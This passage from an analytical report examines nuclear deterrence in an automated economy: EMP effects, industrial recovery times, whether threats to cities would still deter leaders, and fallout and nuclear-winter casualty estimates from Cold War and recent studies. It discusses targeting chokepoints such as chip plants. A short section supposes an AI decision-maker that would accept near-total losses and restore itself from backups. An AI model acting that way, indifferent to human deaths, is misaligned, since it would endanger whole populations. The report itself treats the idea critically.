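A nuclear explosion high above a country could damage many of these systems at once through an electromagnetic pulse (EMP). Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of air molecules, and the moving electrons give off a burst of radio energy. This burst induces sudden voltages in wires and circuits. A slower part of the pulse drives currents through long power lines and can overheat transformers.

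Sastry and colleagues warned that the electromagnetic pulse (EMP) from one megaton exploding 200 miles above the central United States might severely disrupt electrical and electronic systems nationwide. But they left EMP out of their simulations because they could not estimate its effects reliably. The line of sight from that height reaches the ground up to about 1,200 miles away, which covers most of the continental United States. In 1962, the pulse from an American nuclear test over the Pacific put out some streetlights in Hawaii, about 900 miles away. Nobody has exposed a modern power grid to such a pulse, so estimates of the permanent damage are uncertain.

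Dispersal gives little protection against electromagnetic pulse (EMP). Destroying 5,000 separate factories by blast takes thousands of warheads, but a single nuclear explosion in space could expose most or all of them to the pulse. Metal enclosures and surge protectors work better because they can keep the pulse out of equipment. An underground plant with its own power also has fewer long cables to carry the surge inside.

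A country could also store spare chips and transformers. Sastry and colleagues objected that stockpiles only delay a collapse, and that large ones, such as the American oil reserve, would become targets. Chips would be harder to target than oil because a government could hide several years' supply in a few ordinary buildings. A delay may also be enough. *The Effects of Nuclear War* describes recovery as a race to restore production before stocks run out, so a stockpile only has to last until new plants open.

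### How long would rebuilding take?

Suppose a fraction *f* of a country's industry survives, and the survivors can double their capacity every *T* years. The time needed to regain the prewar level is then

*t* = *T* × log₂(1 ÷ *f*).

The logarithm counts the doublings. An economy reduced to a quarter of its former size needs two.

| Industry surviving | Doubling every year | Doubling every 5 years | Doubling every 20 years |
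|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 year | 5 years | 20 years |
| 10% | 3.3 years | 17 years | 66 years |
| 1% | 6.6 years | 33 years | 133 years |

The formula helps explain the older forecasts. If the B country held half of American industry, Kahn's ten years would require growth of about 7 percent a year. Under SRI's assumption about capital, a country that invested a fifth of its output would grow by 10 percent a year, ignoring wear and tear, and double its output in about seven years. In just under 15 years, it could recover from losing three-quarters of its industry. If robot factories doubled every year, as Davidson and Hadshar forecast, the same recovery would take two years.

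If industry doubled every year, extra destruction would cause little extra delay. In the invented country with 5,000 separate sites, 3,125 warheads would destroy half the industry, which would take a year to replace. Another 2,500 warheads, aimed only at surviving sites, would raise the destruction to 90 percent but add only 2.3 years to the recovery.

A shortage of one input can undo this advantage. Suppose half the factories survive but only a fifth of the chip plants, and the country has no stockpile of chips. Suppose also that every product needs its usual share of chips and that chipmaking capacity takes three years to double. Chip production then needs 3 × log₂5, or about seven years, to return to its old level, and the other factories cannot return to full output any sooner. If only 2 percent of the chip plants survive, this takes about 17 years. If none survive, and the country can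 neither import chips nor build a new plant without them, the formula gives no finite recovery time.

Recovery takes as long as replacing the slowest essential input, so an attacker would look for one whose production is concentrated and slow to rebuild. By the 1987 figures, 39 weapons could have reduced American semiconductor capacity to a fifth of its previous level if all of them had worked. The defender could respond by putting most of its investment into chip plants, salvaging chips from damaged machines or redesigning robots to use simpler chips. Advanced AI might find substitutes faster than human engineers would, but new plants would still take time to build.

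These recovery times apply only if the attacks have stopped. An enemy with warheads in reserve could wait until a new chip plant was nearly finished and then destroy it, much as Allied bombers kept returning to the oil plant at Leuna.

Even an undisturbed recovery might not restore the country's position against a rival. Suppose two countries of equal size both double their industry every year, and one loses half of its factories. It regains its former size after a year, but by then its rival has doubled too, and the rival stays twice as large for as long as both grow at the same rate. Fast rebuilding would therefore reassure a leader who cared mainly about the country's own prosperity much more than one who feared falling behind, unless retaliation had damaged the rival just as badly.

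## Would a threat to people who no longer produce still deter?

Governments have had practical as well as moral reasons to protect city dwellers, who staff the factories, pay taxes and serve in the army. If machines in remote places did most of that work, a government that lost a city would lose little that it needed to fight a war or rebuild afterward. Leaders with deep bunkers might also expect to survive. Some writers on AI conclude that threats against cities would then deter leaders less.

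### The argument and its arithmetic

In a reply to a reader of *Superintelligence vs the second strike*, its author argues that a state that has "automated away the instrumental need to defend" its civilians has a "perverse strategic incentive" to stop caring about them, provided the people who make the decisions are themselves safe from the consequences. The author calls this the military version of gradual disempowerment, the idea that people will lose influence over governments and companies that no longer need their labor.

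The author worries more that leaders would take more risks short of war, such as seizing resources or negotiating on the brink of war, than that they would start a nuclear war expecting to win it. In one example, a US demand for a larger share of the moon's surface leads to an accidental war.

In 1946 Brodie considered the reverse situation, in which an aggressor might empty its cities as it attacked so that nobody would be there when retaliation came. He answered that this would not save the cities' enormous industrial plant, which a nation could not do without for long. In an automated economy, the plant would already be elsewhere while the people remained in the cities, so any deterrent effect would depend mostly on how much the leaders cared about those people.

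A simple formula separates the two kinds of value. As before, *p* is the chance that retaliation arrives. Let *a* be the value that leaders put on the people in the threatened cities for their own sake, and *b* the value they put on the country's production. Let *e* be the share of that production that an attack on the cities would destroy. If aggression would bring the leaders a gain of *g*, the threat deters them when

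*p* × (*a* + *e* × *b*) > *g*.

Suppose retaliation has an even chance of arriving, and two governments each value their people and production at a combined 100 but divide that total differently.

| What the leaders value | Expected loss with all production in the cities (*e* = 1) | Expected loss with a tenth of it there (*e* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| People 60, production 40 | 50 | 32 |
| People 10, production 90 | 50 | 9.5 |

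While production is in the cities, the same threats deter a government that values people and one that cares mainly about production, so a rival doesn't need to know which it faces. After production moves out, a gain worth 20 would tempt the government that cares mainly about production but not the one that values people. A rival could restore the original expected loss for the government that values people by raising the chance of retaliation from 50 to 78 percent. The government that cares mainly about production would expect to lose only 19 even if retaliation were certain.

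Automation alone does not lower *e*. Xiaomi's phone factory needs few workers, but it is on the edge of Beijing. A rival can also raise *e* again by aiming spare warheads at the remote plants. If they destroyed a fifth of those plants, the expected loss for the government that cares mainly about production would rise from 9.5 to 17.6, about a third of the expected loss before the move. Remote plants may also depend on the cities for customers, and a phone factory inside a mountain is worth little to a government if most of the people who bought its phones are dead.

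Leaders don't calculate this neatly. *Superintelligence vs the second strike* itself notes that a leader might endure a great deal of pain without escalating, or react violently to a minor provocation on a sensitive issue. Still, the formula shows that the argument depends mainly on how *a* compares with *b*. Nobody can measure either directly, so the evidence has to come from what leaders have said and done.

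### Is one city enough?

In 1969 McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote that political leaders would regard any decision that brought one hydrogen bomb down on one of their own cities as "a catastrophic blunder." Bundy thought that analysts who described tens of millions of deaths as acceptable were living in an unreal world. Boyd (2016) starts from this view in *Revealed Preference and the Minimum Requirements of Nuclear Deterrence*. McNamara had privately reached a similar view during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, according to Shapley's biography, *Promise and Power*. He decided that even one Soviet warhead on one American city was unacceptable. But within weeks he told Kennedy that deterring the Soviet Union might require the ability to kill 55 million people.

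Boyd judges leaders' real preferences by their policies. The United States has paid for radiation detectors at nearly 500 border crossings and airports in the former Soviet Union, and has installed about 1,400 at its own ports. It invaded Iraq partly because it feared an Iraqi nuclear program. Boyd infers that any state that could set off one nuclear weapon in an American city may be able to deter the United States.

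One objection is that leaders might take a risk to protect a vital interest even if they would never accept that risk in peacetime. Boyd finds it hard to believe that the same minds could hold such different attitudes. The objection deserves more weight, because a country that backs down in a crisis might lose an ally or its independence, while radiation detectors cost only money.

Boyd's evidence does help us compare *a* and *b*. A widely cited study estimated that a 10-kiloton bomb in New York could kill as many as 500,000 people, about 0.15 percent of the American population. The New York metropolitan area produces roughly 8 percent of the country's output, and a bomb of that size would destroy only part of the area. Lost production can hardly explain why American leaders fear such an attack so much. They more likely fear the deaths themselves, the public's anger, or further attacks, all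 of which they would still have reason to fear if the city had no factories.

Strategists in countries with small arsenals also tend to measure deterrence by the number of cities threatened. Boyd quotes the Indian strategist K. Subrahmanyam, who wrote that one bomb on one city was now recognized as unacceptable, and two other Indian scholars who thought that threatening three or five Chinese cities would be enough. A Chinese general, Pan Zhenqiang, expected that the prospect of losing one or two big cities would make the United States hesitate. These writers had some interest in believing that a few weapons are enough, since their countries had only a few.

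Lieber and Press, the political scientists who studied missile accuracy, reject the one-city threshold. They argue that countries have often started wars despite risks more frightening than the loss of a city. Another critic, Ward Wilson, points to Japan, whose leaders kept fighting in 1945 after conventional bombing had burned most of their large cities. Wilson thinks Japan surrendered because the Soviet Union declared war on it. Boyd replies that such critics have to go back seventy years for examples, and that the wartime rulers of a martial culture are a poor guide to modern leaders.

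Another reason Japan is weak evidence about deterrence is that its leaders were already losing a war, whereas a leader deciding whether to start one can still avoid the losses. If Wilson is right, the threat to Japan's cities failed even though they held much of its war industry, which would be a reason to doubt threats against cities in general, with or without factories.

### Mao's half of humanity

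Mao Zedong made the best-known statement of indifference to nuclear losses. In November 1957 he told a conference of Communist parties in Moscow that a nuclear war might kill a third, or perhaps half, of the world's 2.7 billion people. He called this very frightening but said it "would not be that bad", because imperialism would be gone and the population would grow back within fifty or a hundred years (*Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong’s Speech*, 1957).

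If Mao meant it, he put a low value on individual lives and a high value on what would eventually replace them. A leader with an automated economy might think about factories similarly. But Mao was describing a war that the West had forced on the Communist countries, and he did not propose to start one. He wanted fifteen years of peace, in which he expected China to raise its steel output from about 5 million tons a year to perhaps 40 million. China also had no atomic bomb at the time, and because it could not retaliate, it had good reason to claim that bombs did not frighten it.

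Mao sounded different at home. In September 1958, while Chinese guns were shelling islands held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan, he told a meeting of officials that both the Americans and China were afraid of war, and that the question was which side was more afraid (*Speech, Mao Zedong at the Fifteenth Meeting of the Supreme State Council*, 1958).

Mao's later conduct suggests that he wanted to protect both industry and people, though not equally. The government put a large share of its investment into the Third Front to place industry out of reach. From 1969 it also had city residents dig tunnels and shelters, largely with their own labor.

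Mao's question about who was more afraid helps explain why leaders' statements are poor evidence. Boyd quotes Herman Kahn as saying that the credibility of a nuclear threat "depends on being willing to accept the other side's retaliatory blow." A leader who seems not to mind losing cities therefore gains an advantage in a crisis, whether or not the indifference is real. Moving production out of the cities would make that indifference more convincing. Rivals might give way because they think the leader has less to lose, or they might build more weapons to compensate. Either could happen even if the leader cared about the people in the cities as much as before.

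### What did Soviet leaders value?

American officials debated this question at length in the late 1970s. According to the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012), a targeting review led by the former State Department official Leon Sloss concluded in 1978 that Soviet leaders believed a nuclear war could be won. On this view, they would judge the outcome by whether their forces could dominate the postwar world, so the United States would have to threaten their army, nuclear forces and means of command to deter them.

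At a White House meeting in April 1979, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, agreed that "the threat to the Soviet population" deterred the Soviet leadership most. The defense secretary, Harold Brown, disagreed. Nobody seems to have argued that ordinary industry mattered most, although destroying the industry critical to recovery had been a goal of the war plans since 1974.

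Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59) on July 25, 1980. It instructed planners to aim a first response mainly at military forces, the system that controlled them, and factories that supported military operations. It also told them to prepare attacks on the political control system and general industry, which a president could order at once or hold back until later. Industrial recovery was no longer a targeting priority. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Carter War Plan Released* (2012) describes the aim as threatening the Soviet Union's ability to wage nuclear war and "maintain its power."

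The theory behind the directive was probably mistaken. The National Security Archive cites post-Cold War research that found Soviet military leaders had no working definition of victory and little confidence that their country could survive a nuclear war. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's leading adviser on Soviet affairs, had already warned that officials might be giving too much weight to Soviet military writings. He pointed out that a Soviet reader of American military writings could easily reach the same conclusion about the United States.

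This evidence suggests that the argument from automation exaggerates how much deterrence ever relied on civilian factories, though it doesn't settle what Soviet leaders valued. Brzezinski and Vance thought the people mattered most, and Brown stressed the armed forces and the leadership. By either account, moving civilian factories into the mountains would have protected one of the less important targets. By Brown's account, moving arms plants and command posts would have mattered more.

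About 27 million Soviet citizens died in the Second World War and their government kept fighting, but Germany had invaded and surrender offered no safety. Those losses don't prove that Soviet leaders could bear almost anything, as people sometimes argue. After the war, Soviet leaders repeatedly backed away from war with the United States, including over Cuba in 1962, when the United States had far more weapons aimed at the Soviet Union than the Soviet Union had that could reach American territory.

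### Bunkers, families and voters

The argument also requires leaders to be safe. A few hundred people could probably survive in the deepest command bunkers, and Lalwani says some of those bunkers could withstand a direct hit. But a ruler needs many more people than that to carry out orders, including generals, police commanders, engineers and regional officials, and most of them have relatives in the cities. Planners in Washington faced this problem in the 1950s, when Chief Justice Earl Warren reportedly returned his pass to a government shelter because there was no pass for his wife.

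A ruler safe from the blast would still have reasons to fear the attack, since there might be little left to rule afterward. Remote factories would still be running, but the public would know that the ruler had risked the capital and lost it. Rivals within the government could use that failure to take power.

Elections give democratic governments another reason to protect people who no longer produce. About half of all Americans have no paid job, mostly because they are children, students or retired, and elected governments spend heavily on them. Retired people produce little but vote in large numbers. As long as elections continue, a government will need its citizens' votes even if it no longer needs their labor, so it has to worry before a war about being seen to risk their lives. That restraint is weaker in a fast-moving crisis, when voters know little about the danger until it is over.

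Wealthy people can influence leaders in any political system. Much of their property is in large cities, and the shares they own in automated companies would lose value if the customers died. They could move themselves and some of their money to safer places, but not their land in the cities.

Autocrats have fewer people to please than elected leaders do. Oil states are roughly comparable to states with automated economies, because their governments get much of their money from an industry that employs few citizens. Many political scientists think this makes rulers less accountable, although others dispute how strong the effect is. But these rulers still depend on soldiers and police, who can refuse to obey. If robots replaced most soldiers and police too, a ruler could lose a city without losing much of the power to govern. That would be a much larger change than automating factories, and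 no government is close to it.

*Superintelligence vs the second strike* expects authoritarian governments to have fewer qualms than democracies about sacrificing people for long-term security. Brodie doubted that this difference existed and thought people exaggerated its importance, because no government's fear of atomic attack was likely to be low. But he was writing when every industrial country kept its production in its cities, so even a dictator who cared nothing for the population had to worry about losing the factories. The argument that leaders would sacrifice their people is weakest for an elected government whose officials live among the voters, and strongest for a small, well-sheltered group that controls both an automated army and an automated economy.

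Shelters for everyone else would weaken the threat in a different way, by reducing the number of people it could kill. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter disputed the common 1950s view that ten hydrogen bombs would be enough to deter an aggressor. He wrote that most of the bombs might never arrive and that quite modest civil defense could keep the damage from the rest within tolerable limits. A Carter-era memorandum published by the U.S. State Department estimated that dispersing even part of the Soviet population might mean tens of millions more initial survivors, and that changes in American targeting could do little to prevent this.

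Automation would make such an evacuation easier to sustain. In the Cold War, a government that emptied its cities would also have stopped most of its factories, so it could not have kept people away for long. If factories could run without workers, residents could stay in the countryside for months, provided they had food and housing. A government that cared deeply about its people might use evacuation to make itself harder to threaten, and its rival could mistake the evacuation for preparation to attack.

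### Decision-makers that can be copied

A reader of *Superintelligence vs the second strike* raised a more extreme possibility, in which AI systems make the decisions themselves. Their owners could spread the computers widely and use backups to restore any AI that an attack destroyed. The reader suggested that an AI might accept losing 99 percent of its own side if the enemy lost everything, because the surviving 1 percent could rebuild and expand without opposition.

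The post's author replied that such an AI belongs to a broader type of decision-maker that cares mainly about future outcomes, can rebuild itself easily and tolerates high risks. It would be willing to strike with a much smaller military or technological lead than a human government would need. In the formula, it might put no value on people and expect to replace its factories, so a threat against cities would have almost no effect on it.

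The reader's example is less favorable to the AI than it seems. A backup needs a working computer, electricity and replacement chips. Even if its economy doubled every year, an AI that kept 1 percent of its industry would take nearly seven years to regain the old level. A neutral country whose industry had equaled the AI's before the attack, and grew equally fast afterward, would stay a hundred times larger, so the AI would still face opposition after destroying one enemy. If that enemy still had submarines at sea, as this report assumes, it could strike again as the AI rebuilt.

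Whether a threat deters an AI also depends more on the AI's goals than on its ability to survive as a copy. A threat to cities would still deter an AI whose goals included the welfare of a country's citizens, because restoring the AI from a backup would not bring back the dead. If its goals had nothing to do with people, a rival would have to threaten something else, such as the computers and power plants it needed to pursue those goals.

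No government is known to have given an AI authority to launch nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use them. AI advisers are likely to come sooner, and they could affect deterrence even if leaders made every final decision. Several Cold War models measured recovery mainly by economic output. An AI adviser that scored war outcomes the same way would rate the deaths of millions of people without jobs as a small loss. Its designers could avoid this by counting deaths separately, but they would have to decide how much weight to give deaths relative to economic losses.

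### Threatening the rulers

If leaders no longer care enough about cities or factories, a rival might threaten the leaders themselves. Let *c* be the value that they put on their own survival and power, and *s* the chance that retaliation, if it arrives, ends either one. The expected loss becomes

*p* × (*a* + *e* × *b* + *s* × *c*).

Moving industry cut the expected loss to 9.5 for the government that valued people at 10 and production at 90. If its leaders value their own position at 100 and retaliation has an even chance of ending their rule, the expected loss rises to 34.5. Better bunkers that cut that chance to one in ten would lower the expected loss to 14.5.

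PD-59 gave leadership targets more prominence, although they had been in the war plans since at least 1974. Officials also listed "targeting to regionalize the Soviet Union" for further study, which presumably meant breaking Moscow's hold on the rest of the country. An attack on police headquarters, party offices and communications might break that hold even if the leaders survived underground. Automated production could make the government's control of the economy easier to break in the same way, because a government that ran thousands of robot factories through a few control networks would lose the factories if it lost the networks.

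When newspapers revealed PD-59 in August 1980, Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists asked who would be there to "turn off the war" if the United States destroyed Soviet command centers. Schelling had raised the same problem in the 1960s. Shulman worried that Soviet leaders would feel more vulnerable, which would make a crisis more dangerous. A ruler who expects to die in the first hour has a reason to fire early, or to let subordinates fire without orders. A rival could reduce the danger by holding back attacks on the leadership, as the directive allowed, but then the leaders would have time to hide.

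A threat to a country's leaders usually threatens a city too, because most governments are based in the middle of cities. An official or analyst interviewed by the broadcaster WGBH noted that the Pentagon and the White House are in greater Washington, and that planners choosing only military targets might want to aim as many as 60 warheads at Moscow. If the leaders moved to remote bunkers, an attack on them could spare the city, but the attacker would have to find them. Leaders are far easier to move than a steelworks, so threatening them requires much better intelligence than threatening factories or cities.

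### Threats that need no target

Goldstein and Salib describe a nuclear threat that would not require locating any targets. A weaker state could hide a large stockpile of nuclear weapons in a remote place on its own territory and threaten to detonate all of it if an enemy was about to destroy the state. The explosions might cause a nuclear winter, in which smoke severely cools the climate. Missile defense would be useless because the state would not launch any missiles.

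*Superintelligence vs the second strike* mentions a related device, a huge "salted" bomb that a desperate state could set off at home. A salted bomb is surrounded with a material such as cobalt, which the explosion makes intensely radioactive. Radioactive cobalt loses half its radioactivity about every five years, so it would take about 35 years to fall to 1 percent. Leaders could not easily wait that long in a bunker, and the wind would carry fallout to mountains as well as cities.

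These threats do not fully solve the problem that automated production creates. Cold and fallout would mainly harm people, crops and livestock, while robots can work in both. A government that cared only about its factories might fear nuclear winter less than a few hundred warheads aimed at its chip plants and power stations. These threats would work better against leaders who care about their people or who expect to live above ground again.

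The threat would also be hard to believe, because the state that carried it out would poison or starve its own population first, along with neutral countries. In 1960 Kahn discussed an extreme version, a "doomsday machine" that would destroy all human life automatically if an enemy crossed a stated line. Making the response automatic solves the problem of credibility, since nobody has to choose to carry it out. But Shapley notes that Kahn thought the machine a terrible idea, mainly because nobody could control it. If such a machine had a 0.5 percent chance of going off by mistake each year, the chance of this happening within fifty years would be about 22 percent.

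An automatic threat has to be public to deter anyone. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand", to make sure its missiles would fire if an attack killed the leadership. It kept the system secret, so American leaders could hardly take it into account. Former Soviet officials have said the system was meant partly to reassure their own side that nobody needed to launch in a hurry. The system also left the final decision to officers in a bunker, which made an accident less likely but restored some doubt about whether anyone would fire.

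Even a public and reliable device would protect against only the gravest dangers. Goldstein and Salib point out that the United States could not credibly threaten Russia with nuclear attack over the invasion of Ukraine, because the stakes were too low for Americans to risk Russian retaliation. Weaker states face a similar difficulty. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs in the 1970s and 1980s and planned to reveal them in stages if Soviet-backed forces invaded, but Boyd reports that its officials never agreed on what to do if the warnings failed. A threat to ruin the climate might deter an invasion aimed at destroying a state, but it would be much less believable as a response to the seizure of an island or a demand for mining rights. Leaders with automated economies might be most tempted to take risks of this second kind.

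## Who would die in an attack on remote industry?

Cold War estimates suggest that moving factories away from people would save many lives, even if an enemy destroyed all the factories. *Casualties Due to Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout* (Daugherty, Levi and von Hippel, 1986) compared three attacks on the United States, each with about 100 one-megaton warheads exploding in the air.

| Targets | Deaths, Hiroshima blast model (millions) | Deaths, merging fires (millions) |
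|---|---|---|
| Centers of the 100 largest urban areas | 14 | 23–56 |
| 101 plants most important to arms production | 11 | 17–38 |
| 99 bomber bases, naval bases, weapon depots and command sites | 3 | 6–19 |

The blast model applies Hiroshima's death rate at each level of blast pressure. The fire model assumes that fires would merge across an area 8 to 15 kilometers in radius before most people inside could escape. Under either model, aiming at arms plants instead of city centers would kill only a fifth to a third fewer people, because most of the plants were in large urban areas such as Los Angeles, Detroit and Philadelphia.

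*The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, summarizes government calculations of how many Americans a Soviet attack would have killed. In these calculations, an attack on nuclear forces and other military targets killed 14 to 27 percent of the population. Adding economic targets raised this to between 35 and 77 percent. Most of those additional deaths might not have occurred if the factories had been in empty country, though this depends on how the attacker destroyed them.

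### Buried targets and fallout

Ordinary buildings collapse at low blast pressure, so an attacker can destroy them over the widest area by exploding a warhead well above the ground. If the fireball never touches the ground, its radioactive material rises into the upper atmosphere and comes down thinly over months or years. Tunnels and missile silos can withstand such a blast, so the attacker has to explode the warhead on or near the ground. The fireball then vaporizes soil, which mixes with the radioactive products of the explosion and condenses into particles. Many of these land within a day in a long strip downwind, as local fallout.

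Earth-penetrating weapons have the same problem, because they burrow only a few meters, far too shallow to contain the explosion. The National Academies' 2005 study of these weapons found that one would cause about as many casualties as a surface burst of the same yield. But an attacker could use a smaller warhead, because a burrowing weapon damages a tunnel more than a surface burst does. For buried targets in remote areas, the study's casualty estimates ranged from hundreds at low yields to hundreds of thousands at high yields with unfavorable winds.

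Warheads with newer fuzes can destroy a hardened silo by exploding slightly above the ground. *Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks* (2023) estimates that such an explosion produces on average half as much local fallout as a ground burst, with a range from a quarter as much to the same amount. Philippe and Stepanov add that planners who send two warheads to each silo might still explode the second on the ground, because the first could change the terrain unpredictably.

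The height of the explosions can change the death toll by tens of millions. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962) estimated that a surprise Soviet attack on military targets alone would kill 56 million Americans with ground bursts, but 25 million if the warheads aimed at soft targets exploded in the air. For Western Europe, assuming no civil defense, the figures were 85 million and 15 million. Burying factories would make them harder to destroy, but it might endanger more of the country's own people if it led the attacker to use ground bursts.

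### The dispute over missile silos

The closest evidence on remote, hardened industry comes from studies of missile silos, most of which are also far from large cities. In March 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger asked Congress for more options for responding to a limited Soviet attack that caused "relatively few civilian casualties." When senators asked how many he meant, he replied, "15,000, 20,000, 25,000," and never explained where the numbers came from. In September he presented a Pentagon calculation that one-megaton warheads aimed at all 1,054 American silos would kill about 800,000 people.

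Congress had the Office of Technology Assessment convene a panel of experts, who found that the attack the Pentagon had assumed was "evidently not designed to maximize destruction" of the missiles. The Pentagon had also assumed that people would reach well-stocked shelters and stay there for 30 days. It produced new figures in July 1975. The physicists Sidney Drell, who was on the panel, and Frank von Hippel discussed them in *Limited Nuclear War* (Scientific American, 1976). Two 550-kiloton warheads per silo, one exploding in the air and one on the ground, would kill 5.6 million people and destroy 42 percent of the silos. Two three-megaton warheads per silo would kill 18.3 million people and destroy 80 percent.

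Drell and von Hippel concluded that an attack that killed few people would achieve little militarily, while an effective one would kill millions. They opposed the new silo-destroying weapons that Schlesinger wanted, but the Pentagon's revised figures support them on this point. An attacker aiming at hardened factories would face the same dilemma. It would be much less severe for ordinary buildings, which airbursts can destroy.

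By 1979, government studies had estimated that an attack on the silos would kill 2 million to 20 million people within 30 days, according to *The Effects of Nuclear War*. Much of the range comes from differences in the size of the warheads and the height of the explosions.

| Warheads aimed at each American silo | Deaths, % of US population |
|---|---|
| Two of 550 kilotons, both in the air | 1 |
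| Two of 550 kilotons, one in the air and one on the ground | 3 |
| Two of 3 megatons, one in the air and one on the ground | 8 |
| Two of 3 megatons, both on the ground | 10 |

Shelter matters as much. Analysts rate a shelter by its protection factor, the number by which it divides the outdoor radiation dose. In an attack that also hit bomber and submarine bases, 22 million people would die if everyone had a protection factor of 3, about what people get in daily life. If people used existing shelters near their homes, 14 million would die, and if everyone reached a shelter with a factor of at least 25, 2 million would. Casualties could also vary threefold with seasonal winds. The Office of Technology Assessment thought estimates below 8 to 10 million required quite optimistic assumptions, and the highest estimates were plausible only if no crisis beforehand had given people time to learn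 about fallout.

*The Effects of Nuclear War* found that an attack on silos alone would do less harm than one that included bases near cities, but that weapon size, the share of surface bursts and the weather could each make as much difference as the choice of targets. Many people at the time had expected an attack on silos alone to do far less harm. Most of the later cancers would come from the strikes on silos, because those release most of the radiation. Remote targets therefore reduce deaths reliably only if the attacker also avoids surface bursts.

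Daugherty and colleagues later estimated that an attack on 1,215 American nuclear targets would kill 13 to 34 million people, compared with 3.2 to 16.3 million in the Pentagon's 1975 estimates for a similar attack. When they used the Pentagon's radiation assumptions and left out cancer, they estimated 4.9 million deaths from an attack on silos alone, close to the Pentagon's 5.6 million. Their totals were higher because they included more targets, deadlier fires, cancers and the possibility that a smaller dose of radiation would kill. They also doubted claims that improvised shelters could give protection factors above 100. Someone who spent two days behind a perfect shield and then went outside for two hours a day would have an effective factor of only about 20.

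### What newer weather data adds

The older studies used typical winds for a month or season. In Scientific American's *Who Would Take the Brunt of an Attack* (2023), Sébastien Philippe of Princeton University described simulations that used archived weather for every day of 2021. In each simulation, an 800-kiloton warhead exploded at each of 450 American silos. Deaths from four days of radiation ranged from 340,000 for an attack on July 1 to 4.6 million for one on December 2, and averaged 1.4 million. Philippe warned that the number could be twice as high without adequate shelter.

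The average is lower than most of the 1970s estimates mainly because there are fewer silos to attack and the simulated warheads have less total yield. The average amounts to about 3,900 deaths per megaton, compared with 4,800 in the Pentagon's estimate of 5.6 million.

Philippe and Stepanov applied similar methods to about 270 silos that China was building in three remote fields, with two 300-kiloton ground bursts on each silo. Even if people sheltered, an average of 4.6 million in China would die, and about 14 million would die on the worst day. Without shelter, the average would be 18 million. The Ordos field in Inner Mongolia has fewer than a third of the silos but would account for 70 percent of the deaths. It is about 700 kilometers west of Beijing, and high-altitude winds often blow east.

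Choosing a site with few neighbors is therefore not enough to protect people from fallout. Huawei's data center near Hohhot is also in Inner Mongolia, roughly between the Ordos field and Beijing. It is in ordinary buildings, so an attacker could destroy it with an airburst that produced little local fallout. If China buried it, the attacker would have more reason to use a surface burst upwind of Beijing.

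These studies allow a very rough estimate for industry. The United States and Russia each have about 1,700 deployed warheads. If an attacker exploded that many 300-kiloton warheads on the ground at hardened plants, fallout would kill about 2 million people at the American rate of deaths per megaton and more than 14 million at the Chinese rate. If the plants were in ordinary buildings, the attacker could explode the warheads in the air, and each would wreck houses across about 45 square kilometers. Even if everyone in those areas died, the toll would be about 770,000 with ten residents per square kilometer, and about 77,000 in a desert with one resident per square kilometer.

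The fallout figures are especially uncertain. The Chinese study counts two weeks of radiation and the American one four days. Plants spread across a country would also produce a different pattern of fallout than a few missile fields.

### Smoke from burning cities

Fallout does most of its harm within a few hundred kilometers, but smoke could affect the whole world. Nuclear explosions over cities and industrial areas start large fires, which may carry smoke above the clouds into the stratosphere. *Public health and nuclear winter* explains that rain doesn't wash the smoke out there, so it can spread around the globe and block sunlight for years. The resulting nuclear winter could ruin harvests in countries far from the war.

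Burning cities produce so much smoke because they pack buildings, furniture, fuel and plastics close together. A data center in a desert has much less around it to burn, and a workshop inside a mountain has almost nothing. An attack on remote industry should therefore produce less smoke, provided the attacker spares the cities. But refineries, chemical plants and oil fields can produce thick smoke wherever they are, and explosions over forests could start wildfires.

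Scientists disagree about how severe the cooling would be. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia. It also cites Reisner and colleagues, who expect fires to produce and spread less soot. Models can differ widely even for the same amount of soot. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) compares simulations of a war between India and Pakistan that puts 5 million metric tons of soot into the air. Their estimates of the loss of ozone, which shields people and crops from ultraviolet light, range from 20 to about 40 percent.

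*The Science of Nuclear Winter* (CISAC, 2026) announced a Stanford lecture by Brian Toon, one of the scientists who developed the theory of nuclear winter. It said that explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, ten times as many as fallout, and that environmental change and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many as the explosions. If those ratios are even roughly right, sparing cities would prevent far more deaths than the fallout from remote targets would cause.

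The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress requested, did not settle the dispute. Its committee reviewed existing research but did no new modeling, and its assignment excluded fallout. The committee found particularly large uncertainties in what would burn, how much soot the fires would produce and how societies would respond. It also said that many earlier studies had assumed far larger wars than today's arsenals allow, and it called for new scenarios with a realistic mix of urban and non-urban targets. Without such scenarios, any estimate of the smoke from an attack on remote industry alone is mostly guesswork.

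*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as still divided. A United Nations panel is updating the assessment of nuclear war's effects, according to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026).

### City dwellers without supplies

An attack on remote industry could kill people in cities that no warhead hits, because the destroyed plants would no longer supply them. If an attack destroyed a city and its factories together, many of the people who depended on those factories would die in the explosions. If the factories were remote, most of those people would survive the attack and still need electricity, clean water, medicine and food. Dialysis patients would be in danger within days of losing power or supplies, and people who need insulin would be in danger once local stocks ran out.

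In *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2026), the political scientist Nick Ritchie argues that even a "limited" nuclear exchange could cause water and power systems to collapse and food prices to soar far from any explosion. Daugherty and colleagues warned that starvation, disease and exposure might kill at least as many people as the direct effects they had calculated. In the MIT simulation of an attack on American fuel supplies, the resulting shortages killed far more people than the explosions.

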